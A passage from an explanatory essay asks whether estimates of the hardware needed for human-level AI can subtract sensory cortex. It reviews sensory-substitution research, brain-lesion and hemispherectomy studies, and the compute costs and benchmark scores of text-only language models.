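Koch and colleagues' total is probably too high, because they treated each cell as independent, although neighbouring cells send some of the same information. The figure for The vOICe is also too high. It counts the grey level of every point in full, even where a listener could have predicted it from the points around it, and assumes that the listener hears everything perfectly. The information that reaches a user's brain must be well below 15,600 bits a second.

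### How well can people see with sound?

Striem-Amit, Guendelman and Amedi (2012), in *‘Visual’ Acuity of the Congenitally Blind Using Visual-to-Auditory Sensory Substitution*, gave nine blind people a standard eye test using a version of The vOICe with 25,344 points. They had trained for an average of 73 hours, mostly in weekly two-hour lessons. In the test, they heard the image of a letter E converted to sound and had to say which of four directions it pointed in. The letters got smaller as the test went on.

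Their scores ranged from 20/200 to 20/600. Someone with a score of 20/200 has to be 20 feet away to make out what a person with normal sight can make out from 200 feet. Five of the nine participants did better than 20/400, the World Health Organization's threshold for blindness. People using a tongue display had managed 20/860 in an earlier test, and the best result from an experimental retinal implant at the time was 20/1000. The median participant seemed to use the equivalent of about 4,500 of the 25,344 points.

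The eye test measured detail but not speed. Participants took about nine seconds per letter. Choosing one of four directions conveys 2 bits, so they produced at most about 0.2 bits a second. Zheng and Meister consider 10 bits a second typical of human behaviour. Nobody had told the participants to hurry, but people with normal sight don't need nine seconds to see which way a letter is facing.

Recognising objects takes a lot of practice too. In *Shape conveyed by visual-to-auditory sensory substitution activates the lateral occipital complex* (Amedi, Stern and colleagues, 2007), five sighted people with 40 hours of training chose the right name for unfamiliar objects from four options 69.5% of the time. Six blind people trained by another team correctly identified whether a sound represented a face, a house, a letter or some other kind of thing 78% of the time.

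Brown, Simpson and Proulx (2014), in *Visual objects in the auditory system in sensory substitution*, found that untrained people stopped getting better at recognising objects once the picture had 8 by 8 points, or 256 bits per scan with 16 grey levels. Beginners are limited by their ability to interpret the sound, and the device could send far more information than they can use.

People can pick up the basic code quickly, though. Kucinkas, Retsa and colleagues (2025), in *Learning visual to auditory sensory substitution reveals flexibility*, taught 60 sighted adults to match sounds with simple black-and-white images. One group used the normal code, and another used a code in which pitch stood for horizontal position and time for vertical position. A control group learned an arbitrary note for each image. Within half an hour, both groups with a systematic code, but not the control group,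 could identify new images more often than by guessing. Accuracy was still low. Across all three groups, people identified 60% of practised images and 30% of new ones, when guessing among five options would have given 20%.

The team found no significant difference between the two systematic codes, so people may not need a code that fits the common association of high notes with high places. But people did better with the normal code by about nine percentage points, and with 20 people in each group, a real advantage of that size could easily go undetected. In an earlier experiment, swapping the axes made the sounds harder for beginners to interpret.

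### Shapes, letters and faces

Amedi and colleagues asked whether these sounds reach the part of visual cortex that processes shape. One area on the side of the occipital lobe responds when people recognise an object by sight or touch, but not when they recognise it by its usual noise, such as an animal's cry. Such noises don't convey the object's shape, but The vOICe's sounds do.

The team scanned seven trained users, two of them blind, and five sighted controls. The controls had spent six to eight hours memorizing which sound went with each of eight objects, but nobody had taught them to work out a shape from a sound. Before the scan, everyone could name all eight objects correctly. The shape area responded to the sounds in all seven trained users and in none of the controls.

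Both groups heard the same sounds and gave the same answers, so the difference seems to be that the trained users extracted a shape, which also let them deal with objects they hadn't met before. On the test of unfamiliar objects, the trained sighted users scored 69.5% and the controls scored 30.8%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing.

To find out whether this activity is useful, Merabet, Battelli and colleagues (2009), in *Functional recruitment of visual cortex for sound encoded object identification*, used magnetic pulses to disrupt part of the occipital cortex in a blind user of The vOICe. They located the site by scanning the user's brain. The pulses badly impaired the user's ability to identify objects but had no effect on performance in a visual imagery task. Although the study had only one participant, the result fits the earlier experiments in which magnetic pulses disrupted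 Braille reading.

Reading gives a more specific test. In sighted readers, a small area on the underside of the left hemisphere responds more to letters than to other images. Striem-Amit, Cohen and colleagues (2012), in *Reading with Sounds*, taught people born blind to recognise printed letters, faces, houses, body postures and everyday objects through The vOICe. In every participant, roughly the same area responded more to letters than to the other categories. It also responded more when participants heard a letter's shape through The vOICe than when they heard its name or imagined it in Braille, so the response can't simply come from thinking about letters.

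One woman in the study read Braille fluently but had never learned the shapes of printed Hebrew letters. The team scanned her before and after a two-hour lesson in a few of them. After the lesson, her reading area had begun to respond to their sounds. As with the sighted people who learned Braille, the connections she needed were probably there already.

Researchers have found similar matches for other kinds of image. In *Sound-encoded faces activate the left fusiform face area in the early blind*, Plaza, Renier and colleagues (2023) taught people blind from an early age to distinguish simple drawings of faces and houses by sound. An area that responds more strongly to faces in sighted people did so in these blind people too. *Training-induced plasticity enables visualizing sounds with a visual-to-auditory conversion device* describes the same result for silhouettes of bodies. In sighted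 people, areas along the bottom of the brain mainly identify objects, and areas towards the top locate them. Striem-Amit's doctoral thesis reports that this division also appears when people born blind listen for the shape or location of something in a soundscape.

### Do areas specialise by task?

These results support the view that such areas specialise in a task rather than a sense. The shape area would then look visual in sighted people only because vision normally supplies the best information about shape. The reading area's task may be to link letter shapes to the sounds of language, which would explain why it lies in a place with good connections to language areas.

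The rewired ferrets suggest that cortex can work with different kinds of input, while Makin and Krakauer argue that its function tends to stay the same. Both could be true if a cortical area calculates shape from any source, because its input could then change without changing its function.

But activity in visual cortex doesn't prove that the calculation happens there, because other parts of the brain might work out the shape and send it the answer. *Are Supramodality and Cross-Modal Plasticity the Yin and Yang of Brain Development?*, a review, cites evidence that in blind users, signals from higher areas drive most of the occipital response. In the reading experiment, the researchers reasoned that if frontal language areas were sending the signal, those areas would also show a preference for letters. They found no such preference, but they warn that failing to find something in a scan is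 weak evidence that it isn't there.

Mental imagery might also explain the results from sighted users, who could hear a sound, recognise the object and picture it. Amedi and colleagues think this unlikely, because it would require all the trained users, and none of the controls, to form images. Imagery is an even weaker explanation for the results from people born blind, who had no visual experiences to remember. *Crossmodal Recruitment of the Ventral Visual Stream in Congenital Blindness* reports that when people born blind felt shapes on a tongue display, they used many of the areas sighted people use to recognise shapes by eye.

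Only the blind participants in that experiment showed significant activity in occipital cortex, while Amedi's sighted users showed it as well. Amedi's users had trained for 40 hours, so sighted people may just need more training. Or the tongue experiment may have detected a change that blindness causes, while The vOICe experiment detected something present in everyone. Few of these studies have more than a dozen or so participants, so differences between them are weak evidence.

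### Seeing or reading?

Deroy and Auvray think people have been too quick to describe all this as a kind of seeing, and compare it to reading instead. A child who learns to read already understands spoken words and learns a code that gets to the same words through the eyes, without gaining a new sense. In the same way, they argue, someone using The vOICe already knows what a right angle or a cup is from other experience, and learns to judge that a certain sound stands for it. With practice, the judgement becomes fast and automatic.

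The pattern of learning fits this quite well. Users recognise new objects faster when the objects belong to a category they trained on, which suggests that they rely on knowledge of the category as well as on the sound. Nobody had shown that users of these devices could follow several moving objects at once, as people can with vision. Much of the evidence that users experience objects out in the world comes from a few personal reports. The most quoted is by a philosophy student, who may have had expectations about what the experience should be like.

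Researchers used magnetic pulses to stimulate the visual cortex of people trained to use a tongue display. In response, four of the 13 blind participants felt something on the tongue, much as some Braille readers had felt touches on their fingers. None of them seems to have had a visual experience.

Deroy and Auvray may well be right about the experience, but the comparison with reading doesn't show that visual cortex is unnecessary. Reading takes years of effort to learn, and in sighted people it depends heavily on a specialised part of visual cortex. If using The vOICe is like reading, we should expect it to recruit areas that process shape.

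The comparison weakens any argument from the low input rate. A reader can picture a scene from a sentence of a few dozen bits because they already know most of what the sentence leaves out. Similarly, a user of The vOICe who recognises a cup from a crude sound has already handled hundreds of cups. So 15,600 bits a second may be enough to apply knowledge of space and objects but not to acquire it. People born blind acquire this knowledge through touch and movement, and no child has had to learn it from The vOICe alone.

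### Why few people use them

After more than fifty years of research, sensory substitution devices are still rare outside laboratories. *iReach*, a 2025 paper on a device for babies with impaired vision, attributes this to the amount of sound or touch the devices produce, which is often more than people can process. Soundscapes played through headphones can also make it harder to hear the traffic noise and conversation that blind people already use to get around.

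*Re-imagining sensory substitution through gestural control*, also from 2025, makes the related criticism that most devices convey everything in front of the camera all the time, whatever the user wants to know. It suggests computer vision as an alternative, since software can now identify an object, work out how far away it is or read a sign, and then pass on only that information. This is probably more useful to someone looking for a door, but the computer then does much of the perceptual work that The vOICe leaves to the user's brain.

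Recent research on learning hasn't shown that better training would change this. *Early acquisition efficiency in visual-to-auditory sensory substitution* (August 2026) compared ways of teaching people to interpret such sounds, but it tested blindfolded sighted adults and makes no claim about everyday use. *Advances in Technology-Assisted Visual Rehabilitation Therapies*, a May 2026 review, is more positive about what blind people can learn to recognise, including faces and emotional expressions, but recognising an expression after many lessons is much less demanding than noticing one during a conversation.

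The poor uptake matters for the hardware estimate because it limits what counts as "enough input". A person can slowly work out what is on a table from a low-bandwidth sound signal, but the signal can't yet replace vision for catching a ball or driving a car. The full-range target includes tasks like these.

### What a machine would still have to pay for

A machine that needs only a rough idea of its surroundings could probably manage with much less computing for perception than the human visual system does. The image classifier CoAtNet-7 needs about 2.6 × 10¹³ FLOP/s to process ten 512-by-512-pixel pictures a second. Meijer's prototype conveys about 1/670 as many pixels a second. If the computing fell in proportion, a classifier with that input would need only about 4 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. The real saving might be smaller, because recognising a chair in a blurry picture takes at least as much knowledge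 of chairs as recognising it in a sharp one.

An estimate based on the brain, though, changes little whether the machine has poor eyesight or none. Suppose sight accounts for 27% of an estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, in line with its share of the cortex. Removing all of that 27% leaves 7.3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, and keeping a tenth of it leaves 7.6 × 10¹⁴.

What the 27% is for matters more. If the later visual areas calculate shape and location from any input, removing the camera doesn't remove the need for them. A machine that has to plan a route or check a geometric construction needs some way to represent space, even if the problem arrives as text. It might do this with much less hardware than the brain uses, for instance with coordinates and algebra, but a forecaster who subtracts all of visual cortex assumes that it needs none. The exclusion argument works only if the target abilities don't depend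 on shape and space, which is a much stronger requirement than not depending on sight.

However, the magnetic pulses that stopped Merabet's blind user from identifying objects didn't affect the imagery task, so an area can be important for working out a shape from incoming signals without being needed to imagine one. If that were true in general, a system that only thinks about shapes could leave out some of the tissue that extracts them. One person and one site can't establish that, especially since other experiments have found that disrupting V1 impairs imagery.

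Amedi's controls suggest that memorisation could also save hardware. Because they had memorised the answers, they named all eight objects correctly without any detectable response in the shape area. A text-only system could likewise learn many facts about shapes from descriptions, which might be enough for most of the questions people ask it. But the controls did little better than chance when they heard an object that wasn't on their list, and much of mathematics and science consists of working out things that nobody has described yet.

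## What happens to intelligence when the cortex is missing?

Missing cortex is a better test of the exclusion argument than blindness. Someone born blind usually still has a visual cortex, and it may be helping them think. When a stroke destroys that tissue or an operation removes it, whatever the person can still do, they do without it.

The timing of the loss matters a lot. An adult has already learned to talk, count and find their way around with a whole brain, so the abilities an adult loses are evidence about the hardware needed to run a trained system. A child who loses cortex at or near birth has to learn everything with what is left, so the abilities that child develops are evidence about the hardware needed for training.

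In both cases, normal reasoning is more informative than impaired reasoning. Someone who reasons normally without a piece of cortex shows that a brain can do so, whereas impaired reasoning may not be due to the missing piece, because whatever destroyed it often damaged other tissue too.

### Losing both visual cortices as an adult

The best-known adult case is a man called TN. At 52 he had two strokes, 36 days apart, which destroyed V1 on both sides of his brain and left him blind. *Neural correlates of body and face perception following bilateral destruction* reports that the first stroke damaged the left occipital lobe and adjacent parts of the parietal and temporal lobes. This paralysed his right side and impaired his language, but he recovered quickly from both. The second stroke damaged the right occipital lobe and took away the rest of his sight, but it produced no other sign of a cognitive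 problem.

TN hasn't lost everything that visual cortex does. He uses a stick and a guide to get around, but in 2008 Beatrice de Gelder and colleagues reported that he could walk down a corridor full of obstacles without either and without hitting anything. He can also tell facial expressions apart better than chance, according to *Audiovisual Association Learning in the Absence of Primary Visual Cortex*, although he can't see colour, movement or the shape of an object. Researchers call this ability blindsight. It is possible because some signals from the eyes reach the rest of the brain without going through V1. *Looming sensitive cortical regions without V1 input* reports that some cortex on the underside of his occipital lobes survived.

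So TN's case is good evidence that an adult can think without V1, and weaker evidence about the rest of visual cortex. The evidence on his thinking is also fairly crude, because a clinical examination is meant to detect problems such as trouble finding words or ignoring one side of space, and could easily miss a fall in IQ from 120 to 110. Testing him properly would be difficult, since much of a standard intelligence test consists of pictures and patterns. He also had 52 years of sight to learn from before his strokes.

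### Which injuries lower general intelligence?

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by comparing hundreds of people with damage in different places. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists call what the tests have in common general intelligence, or *g*. If visual cortex contributes to *g*, people with damage there should score lower on every kind of test.

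*Distributed neural system for general intelligence revealed by lesion mapping* (Gläscher et al., 2010) reports on 241 patients with damage to limited parts of the brain. Low general intelligence (*g*) was associated with damage to a fairly small network in the frontal and parietal lobes, including the white matter (bundles of axons) that connects them. Caltech quotes Ralph Adolphs, one of the researchers, as saying that *g* could instead have depended only on how the whole brain functions, with no areas mattering more than others.

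*Cognition disconnected* (Sozer, Griffis and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, gives a somewhat different map. It analysed 473 patients, all injured as adults, and adjusted for the size of the injury. It linked *g* to white matter in the left hemisphere, to the area where the left temporal, parietal and occipital lobes meet, and to left auditory association areas, which process sounds after the first stage of auditory cortex.

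They also separated *g* from narrower abilities. Two of their patients had low scores for visuospatial ability. One had an injury in the right hemisphere and average *g*, so the problem was specific to visual and spatial tasks. The other had an injury in the left hemisphere and low *g*, which had lowered the visuospatial score. After they removed the effect of *g*, slow performance on processing speed tests was associated with a network that closely resembles the visual system, probably because most of those tests require people to scan a page.

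Damage to the visual system seems to slow people down on visual tests without making them generally less intelligent, which supports leaving visual cortex out of the estimate. The case for leaving out auditory cortex is weaker. Van Essen assigns 8% of the cortex to hearing, and some of the auditory areas in the new map of *g* may belong to that 8%. They might matter because people learn language by ear. Sozer and colleagues doubt that too many verbal tests explain the result, because the tests included about as many visual tasks as verbal ones, but they say they can't explain why *g* depends so much on the left hemisphere. Both maps also link *g* to parts of the parietal lobe, and Van Essen counts a large strip of that lobe as visual.

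But we can't learn from this study what happens to *g* when all of visual cortex is gone. Patients had to complete at least two-thirds of 23 tests to be included, and at least 11 of the tests require sight, so someone as blind as TN couldn't have qualified. Only 82 of the 473 patients had damage on both sides of the brain, so most of those with damaged visual cortex still had healthy visual cortex on the other side. That healthy tissue can't fully explain why visual cortex is missing from the map of *g*, because injuries to the left temporal and parietal lobes lowered *g* even in people whose right hemisphere was fine.

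Protzko and Colom (2021), in *Testing the structure of human cognitive ability*, used brain injuries to choose between theories of why scores on different cognitive tests correlate. Some theories explain the correlation without a single general ability: the abilities support one another, or each test draws on many of the same small processes. If so, damage to one part should lower scores on many tests. Protzko and Colom concluded that injuries to a limited area of cortex cause local deficits, which counts against most theories of this kind.

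If this conclusion is right, losing visual cortex should mostly harm visual tasks, which supports subtracting it from the estimate for a text-only system. But it also supports subtracting almost any other area whose function the machine doesn't need. The conclusion is somewhat at odds with the maps of *g*, which show that injuries in some places lower scores on many kinds of test. Perhaps most areas are needed for a narrow range of tasks, while a few areas, or the connections between them, are needed for many.

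### Growing up without visual cortex

Children who lose visual cortex very early often see better than adults with similar damage. *Visual activation of extra-striate cortex in the absence of V1 activation* reviews the few well-documented cases of damage on both sides of the brain. One child with damage apparently limited to V1 seemed blind at two and a half, but by seven no longer seemed visually impaired. Mundinano, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *More than blindsight*, describe "extraordinary visual capacity" in another child, whose occipital lobes were both injured around the time of birth.

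Children with more extensive damage do worse. *Conscious visual abilities in a patient with early bilateral occipital damage* describes a 21-year-old man who had strokes in both occipital lobes before or during birth and had no V1. His sight was severely impaired, but he could judge the direction of moving dots perfectly as long as they moved fast enough, and his acuity was nearly normal when he could move his head and eyes freely.

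Research on these cases has concentrated on what people can see, so it provides little evidence about how well they reason. But the cases do complicate subtracting sensory cortex from the estimate. If a child without V1 can see, other parts of the brain must be doing work that V1 normally does. Those parts then have to support both vision and thought, so the child's brain is an example of fitting both into less tissue, rather than of a reasoning machine without vision.

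Doctors have measured intelligence in some patients who had parts of the cortex surgically removed. In 2018, Tina Liu and colleagues described a boy, UD, who had his right occipital lobe and much of his right temporal lobe removed when he was almost seven to stop epileptic seizures. He could no longer see the left half of the scene in front of him, but his intelligence stayed above average. Over the next few years, the left side of his brain developed an area that responded to faces, close to the one that responded to written words.

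UD still had a complete visual cortex on the left, and so do most children who have this operation. Granovetter, Maallo and colleagues (2024), in *Functional Resilience of the Neural Visual Recognition System Post-Pediatric Occipitotemporal Resection*, ask whether people need both sides to recognise things. UD's case suggests that one side is enough for recognition and for above-average intelligence, but it can't show that people could do without both.

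### Removing half of the cortex

Surgeons sometimes treat severe epilepsy by removing one hemisphere of the brain (a hemispherectomy) or cutting its connections to the other (a hemispherotomy). Either way, the patient loses the use of half the cortex, slightly more than the 42% that Van Essen assigns to sight, hearing and touch. But the loss includes half of the association cortex and only half of the sensory cortex.

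Pulsifer, Brandt and colleagues (2004), in *The Cognitive Outcome of Hemispherectomy in 71 Children*, followed up patients of Johns Hopkins Hospital who had this surgery at an average age of seven. Nearly all the operations took out the cortex of one hemisphere and left the deeper structures. For 53 of the children, the team had IQ scores from before and after:

| Cause of the seizures | Children | Average IQ before | Average IQ after |
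|---|---|---|---|
| Rasmussen syndrome | 31 | 80.5 | 75.7 |
| Cortical dysplasia | 15 | 40.6 | 40.1 |
| Strokes and other problems with blood vessels | 7 | 72.7 | 78.7 |

Rasmussen syndrome is an inflammation of one hemisphere. In these children, it began at about age six on average. In cortical dysplasia, part of the cortex forms abnormally before birth.

About two-thirds of the children in the table changed by less than 15 points, and of the rest, 11 fell and 8 rose. The removed hemisphere was already badly damaged, and its seizures were disrupting the healthy one. Removing it probably took away some useful tissue but improved conditions for the rest, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. The table therefore doesn't show that half of the cortex contributes almost nothing to intelligence.

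For the children with Rasmussen syndrome, a fairer comparison might be with the scores they would have had without the disease. Most children with this disease develop normally until it starts, so their average would presumably have been about 100. They ended up about 24 points below that, although years of seizures and strong medication must account for part of the difference.

The children's scores depended much more on the disease than on the operation. Children with dysplasia scored far below the others before and after surgery, and Pulsifer and colleagues suggest that their remaining hemisphere may have been abnormal too. Only in Rasmussen syndrome did it matter which hemisphere was removed. Children with that disease who lost the left hemisphere had lower IQs and weaker language than those who lost the right, but they had also scored lower before the operation.

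Good outcomes were unusual in a more recent study of 296 children and adolescents, *Determinants of intellectual and developmental outcomes in a multicenter pediatric hemispherotomy cohort* (Ramantani, Cserpan and colleagues, 2025). After surgery, only 11% scored above 85, compared with about 84% of the general population. Another 16% scored between 70 and 84, 22% between 55 and 69, and 51% below 55. There were no scores from before surgery for comparison. Children did better if their epilepsy had started later and worse if scans also showed abnormalities in the other hemisphere.

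Children who fell ill later did better, even though younger brains are supposed to be better at reorganising. A few years of healthy development before the illness seems to help, though illnesses that start at birth are also more likely to affect the whole brain.

### How good can half a brain be?

A single person who reasons normally with one hemisphere shows that one hemisphere can be enough, however low the average is.

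*Intrinsic Functional Connectivity of the Brain in Adults* (Kliemann, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) reports on six adults who had lost a hemisphere between the ages of three months and 11 years, and who were chosen because they were doing well. Their verbal comprehension scores ranged from 91 to 118 and averaged about 106, slightly above the population average of 100. Their scores for perceptual organisation, or reasoning with pictures and patterns, ranged from 72 to 95 and averaged about 85.

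The gap of roughly 20 points favors the exclusion argument, since the text-only target needs verbal ability more than skill at picture puzzles. But losing a hemisphere also removes half of the field of view and weakens one hand, so some of these people may reason about shapes well but be slow at seeing the pictures or moving the blocks.

Another possibility is crowding, in which the right hemisphere takes over language and has less room for spatial tasks. That predicts low perceptual scores in people who lost the left hemisphere, but the two in this group scored 95 and 89, while the four who lost the right averaged about 82. Two people are too few to rule out crowding, but these scores don't suggest it.

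*Reorganization of the Social Brain* (Kliemann, Adolphs and colleagues, 2021), a second study from the same laboratory, gives full IQ scores. Three adults without a right hemisphere averaged about 94, compared with about 99 for four healthy people matched to them. All three had finished high school, and none was consistently impaired at understanding other people's emotions and intentions.

The result also holds for at least one person who lost the use of a hemisphere as an adult. Fisher, Albrechtsen and colleagues (2022), in *Case Report*, describe a middle-aged man they call high-functioning six years after a massive stroke led to the disconnection of one hemisphere. Like the brains of the six adults in the 2019 study, his had unusually strong links between networks that normally work more separately, such as those for vision and attention. Within each network, the six adults' activity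 looked much like everyone else's. A commentary on the 2019 study, *Functional connectivity after hemispherectomy*, takes this as further evidence that the brain is organised redundantly. That may be right, but scans of people lying still can't show whether a network works as well as it would in a whole brain.

Broad test scores can also miss real losses. *Language after Hemispherotomy in Rasmussen Syndrome* (Varadkar and Tisdall, 2016) summarises a French study of six children who had surgery on the left hemisphere, which normally handles language, between the ages of four and eight. Their verbal comprehension scores returned to normal after three to eight years. But they were still weak at judging grammar, repeating words, producing sentences and listing words quickly, so the right hemisphere had not fully replaced the left.

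### Born without a left temporal lobe

Cases where part of the brain is missing from birth avoid some of these complications, because they may involve no seizures, drugs or surgery. *Hemihydranencephaly* is named after a condition in which one hemisphere fails to develop or is destroyed before birth, and argues that this condition shows more clearly what a single hemisphere can do. It reviews the known cases and concludes that one hemisphere and an apparently intact brainstem are enough for higher cognitive abilities to develop.

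A woman known as EG is missing most of her left temporal lobe, presumably since before or soon after birth. She has an advanced degree and scores normally on language tests. In 2022 Greta Tuckute and colleagues scanned her and found that her language areas were in her right hemisphere. In most people, part of the left frontal lobe handles language. EG's left frontal lobe was intact but showed no detectable response to language, though it did respond when she did difficult tasks that didn't involve language.

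EG's missing tissue overlaps with the area that Sozer and colleagues linked to *g*. An adult who loses the left temporal lobe is likely to have serious trouble with language and score lower on many tests, but EG grew up without one and developed normally. So the maps of *g* show which areas a mature brain has come to depend on, and some of those areas may not be needed for a brain to become intelligent.

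Her case also suggests that regions of cortex aren't interchangeable. Her left frontal lobe was healthy, but language didn't develop there, apparently because the temporal areas it would normally work with were missing. A region's function seems to depend heavily on its connections.

### Life without a cerebellum

Leaving out the cerebellum would lower an estimate based on neuron counts by about 80%, far more than leaving out sensory cortex. A few people are born without a cerebellum. *A new case of complete primary cerebellar agenesis* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2014) describes a woman who reached adulthood before anyone discovered that hers was missing. Nobody could understand her speech until she was six, she never ran or jumped, and she didn't go to school. ScienceAlert also covered her case, in *This woman lived 24 years without knowing*.

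She did better than most people with this condition. Most known cases are infants or children with severe mental impairment, epilepsy and other brain abnormalities. *Absence of associative motor learning and impaired time perception* (2018) describes a 26-year-old woman without a cerebellum who had trouble judging time and couldn't learn a simple association between a signal and a movement. It counts only eleven living cases. *Cerebellar Agenesis and Bilateral Polimicrogyria* warns that the data on such people are scarce and inconsistent, and that many of them turn out to have small remnants of a cerebellum.

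The cerebellum is best known for controlling movement, but it may also contribute to thinking. Each side of the cerebellum normally works with the opposite side of the cortex. *The cerebellum specializes for language*, published in 2026, reports that EG's right cerebellum had an area that responds to language, even though her left cortex had no language areas. It reports the same for someone born without a left hemisphere.

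These cases suggest that a person can reach adulthood and learn to speak without a cerebellum, but they aren't evidence that 80% of the hardware can be removed without reducing intelligence.

### Lorber's student

People who think most of the brain is unnecessary often cite John Lorber, a British paediatrician who studied hydrocephalus, a build-up of fluid inside the brain. In 1980 *Science* reported his claim that one of his patients, a university student, had an IQ of 126 and a first-class degree in mathematics but "virtually no brain". Lorber estimated that the layer of tissue between the fluid and the skull was about a millimetre thick.

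The usual objection is that the cortex is compressed rather than missing. When fluid builds up slowly, it pushes the brain outwards and stretches it thin, and much of the damage is to white matter. The neurons in the cortex may survive in a layer that looks very thin on a scan.

The one-millimetre figure is also questionable. A shell that thick around a sphere the size of a brain has a volume of about 60 cubic centimetres, roughly 4% of a normal brain. Brain tissue is mostly water, which hardly compresses, so compression can't explain a 96% reduction. Either most of the student's brain tissue was gone or the scan missed a lot of it. The second explanation seems much more likely, since other doctors said at the time that such scans were hard to interpret and that a skull could contain much more tissue than they appeared to show.

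Later cases are less spectacular. Kliemann and colleagues cite a 2007 report by Feuillet and colleagues as an example of remarkably preserved cognition in hydrocephalus. The patient, a French civil servant with a family, had an enormously enlarged fluid space in his brain, but his IQ was 75.

A hardware estimate depends on the number of working neurons and synapses, and nobody counted them in either man. Until someone counts them in a comparable case, forecasters can't use hydrocephalus to work out how much to subtract from the estimate.

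### Spare senses or spare capacity?

The evidence about the senses comes mainly from TN and the maps of *g*. It suggests that an adult who has already learned to think can keep doing so after losing most of visual cortex, though it doesn't rule out a modest decline. It provides much less information about hearing, touch and the parietal areas, or about whether someone could become intelligent without any visual cortex.

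The hemispherectomy cases are stronger evidence, but they don't isolate sensory cortex. The people who did well lost half of nearly every kind of cortex, and kept one visual cortex, one auditory cortex and one area for touch. If their scores show that the brain has more hardware than it needs, the estimate should be lower for any machine, whether or not it can see.

TN's permanent blindness fits Zheng and Meister's view that the brain doesn't keep duplicate circuits as spares. The children's cases show that learning can fit more abilities into less tissue if it starts early enough, though it may still take years. A forecaster could use this as a reason to expect a smaller finished system, but not to expect that training it would be easy.

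Subtracting both a hemisphere and the sensory cortex may remove too much. If one hemisphere is enough, half of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is 5 × 10¹⁴. Taking away the 42% of the remaining cortex that Van Essen assigns to sight, hearing and touch leaves 2.9 × 10¹⁴. But no patient has lived with so little, and the remaining sensory cortex may be part of what lets patients manage with one hemisphere. UD's left visual cortex, for example, took on work that the right side would normally have shared.

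A bigger problem with halving the estimate is that the target is far above average intelligence. Carlsmith's target includes a perfect Putnam score, and Byrnes's is to do science as well as von Neumann. The best verbal score among Kliemann's six adults was 118, which about one person in nine reaches. That adult might have scored higher with two hemispheres, and a test given to the general population doesn't measure whether someone could do original mathematics.

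Even if both subtractions were right, they would lower the estimate by only about 0.54 orders of magnitude, roughly a seventh of the width of Carlsmith's main range.

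## What do existing AI systems show about the cost of perception?

Everyone studied so far, including people born blind, had at least some working senses while learning to think. Language models provide a more direct test of whether thinking requires senses, because they learn by predicting text and some have never processed an image or a sound.

### What text-only models can do

By early 2026, text-only models could solve nearly all the problems in some mathematics competitions. *Kimi K2.5* (Kimi Team, 2026), a technical report from Moonshot AI, gives scores on the 2025 AIME, an exam for strong American school students. Two text-only models, Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek-V3.2, scored 94.5% and 93.1%. The four models that could also process images scored between 92.8% and 100%.

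For research, a good example is GLM-5.2, a text-only model with 743 billion parameters (the numbers a network adjusts as it learns). Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the release page for a later model, compares it with several models that can process images. These are percentage scores from July 2026:

| Test | GLM-5.2 (text only) | Kimi K3 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond: graduate-level science questions | 91.2 | 93.5 | 92.6 | 94.1 |
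| CritPt: research-level physics | 20.9 | 23.4 | 28.6 | 32.3 |
| PostTrainBench: improving another AI model by training it further | 34.3 | 36.6 | 41.4 | 34.6 |
| OfficeQA Pro: questions about documents supplied as images | 41.4 | 63.3 | 69.9 | 63.2 |

GLM-5.2 is slightly behind on the first three tests. Kimi K3 has almost four times as many parameters, so the small gaps between the two may have nothing to do with sight. The gap is much larger on OfficeQA Pro, where the documents contain no machine-readable text, so GLM-5.2 presumably had to use other software to read them.

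It also did badly on SWE-Marathon, a test of long programming projects, scoring 13% against Kimi K3's 42%. But GPT-5.5, which can process images, scored only 14%, so a lack of sight probably isn't the reason.

A machine can therefore do a lot of mathematics and science without seeing. This is good evidence for the text-only target, although it doesn't show that a human brain could do the same without its visual cortex.

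### Learning from other people's eyes

Text-only models still benefit from human perception, because people wrote down much of what they saw. *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (Lee, O'Neill and colleagues, 2026) reports how GLM-5.2 did on university-level questions with their pictures removed. The model answered 42.3% of the MMMU-Pro questions correctly, compared with 12.2% expected from random guessing. On an easier set, it answered 63.6% correctly.

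Some of these answers probably came from clues in the wording, and others must have come from general knowledge, since someone who has read enough about a painting can answer questions about it without looking. The team then connected GLM-5.2 to an image encoder, a network that converts pictures into a form the model can use. Its score on accounting questions rose from 36.7% to 56.7%, because the pictures contained figures that the questions didn't repeat. Its score on art questions fell from 63.3% to 56.7%, a drop that may represent only a couple of questions.

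GLM-5.2 is like someone who was born blind and learned about colours from sighted people, except that it has no other senses either. Its success counts against the strong form of grounded cognition, which holds that every thinker needs its own senses. It doesn't show that anyone could have learned science if nobody had ever perceived anything. The people who wrote its training text did the perceiving with their own brains, so the compute used to train and run the model doesn't include the computation that perceiving took.

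### The cost of running a language model

A language model generates text in tokens, which are usually words or parts of words. For each token, the network multiplies every parameter it uses by a signal and adds the result to a running total. That is two operations per parameter, so a model that uses *N* parameters needs about 2*N* FLOP per token.

Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download), has 1.04 trillion parameters but uses only 32 billion of them for any one token. Much of the network consists of 384 "experts", and the model chooses eight of them each time. At 50 tokens a second, it needs:

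2 × 32 × 10⁹ × 50 = 3.2 × 10¹² FLOP/s

Fifty tokens a second is a realistic speed. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* gives 52.8 tokens a second for Claude Opus 5, and *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* gives 62 for Kimi K3. Kimi K3 uses 104 billion parameters per token, so at 62 tokens a second it needs about 1.3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s. Yicai Global's *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* reports that it ranked fourth in the world on a general index of AI ability in July 2026, so this is roughly the computing power needed to run a model close to the best available at the time.

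Carlsmith's preferred estimate for the brain is 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. Kimi K2.5 needs about 1/300 of that and Kimi K3 about 1/80. Leaving half of the brain out of the estimate would raise these fractions to about 1/150 and 1/40. Either way, the models write text with far less computation than Carlsmith's estimate would suggest.

Processing speed gives a misleading idea of the hardware, though. This is what one copy of Kimi K3 would need, compared with the gaming card that Byrnes thinks could probably run a human-level system:

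| | Kimi K3 | One RTX 4090 | Cards needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 1.3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s | 8.3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s | 0.16 |
| Reading parameters from memory | 3.2 terabytes a second | 1 terabyte a second | 3 |
| Storing parameters | 1.4 terabytes | 0.024 terabytes | 58 |

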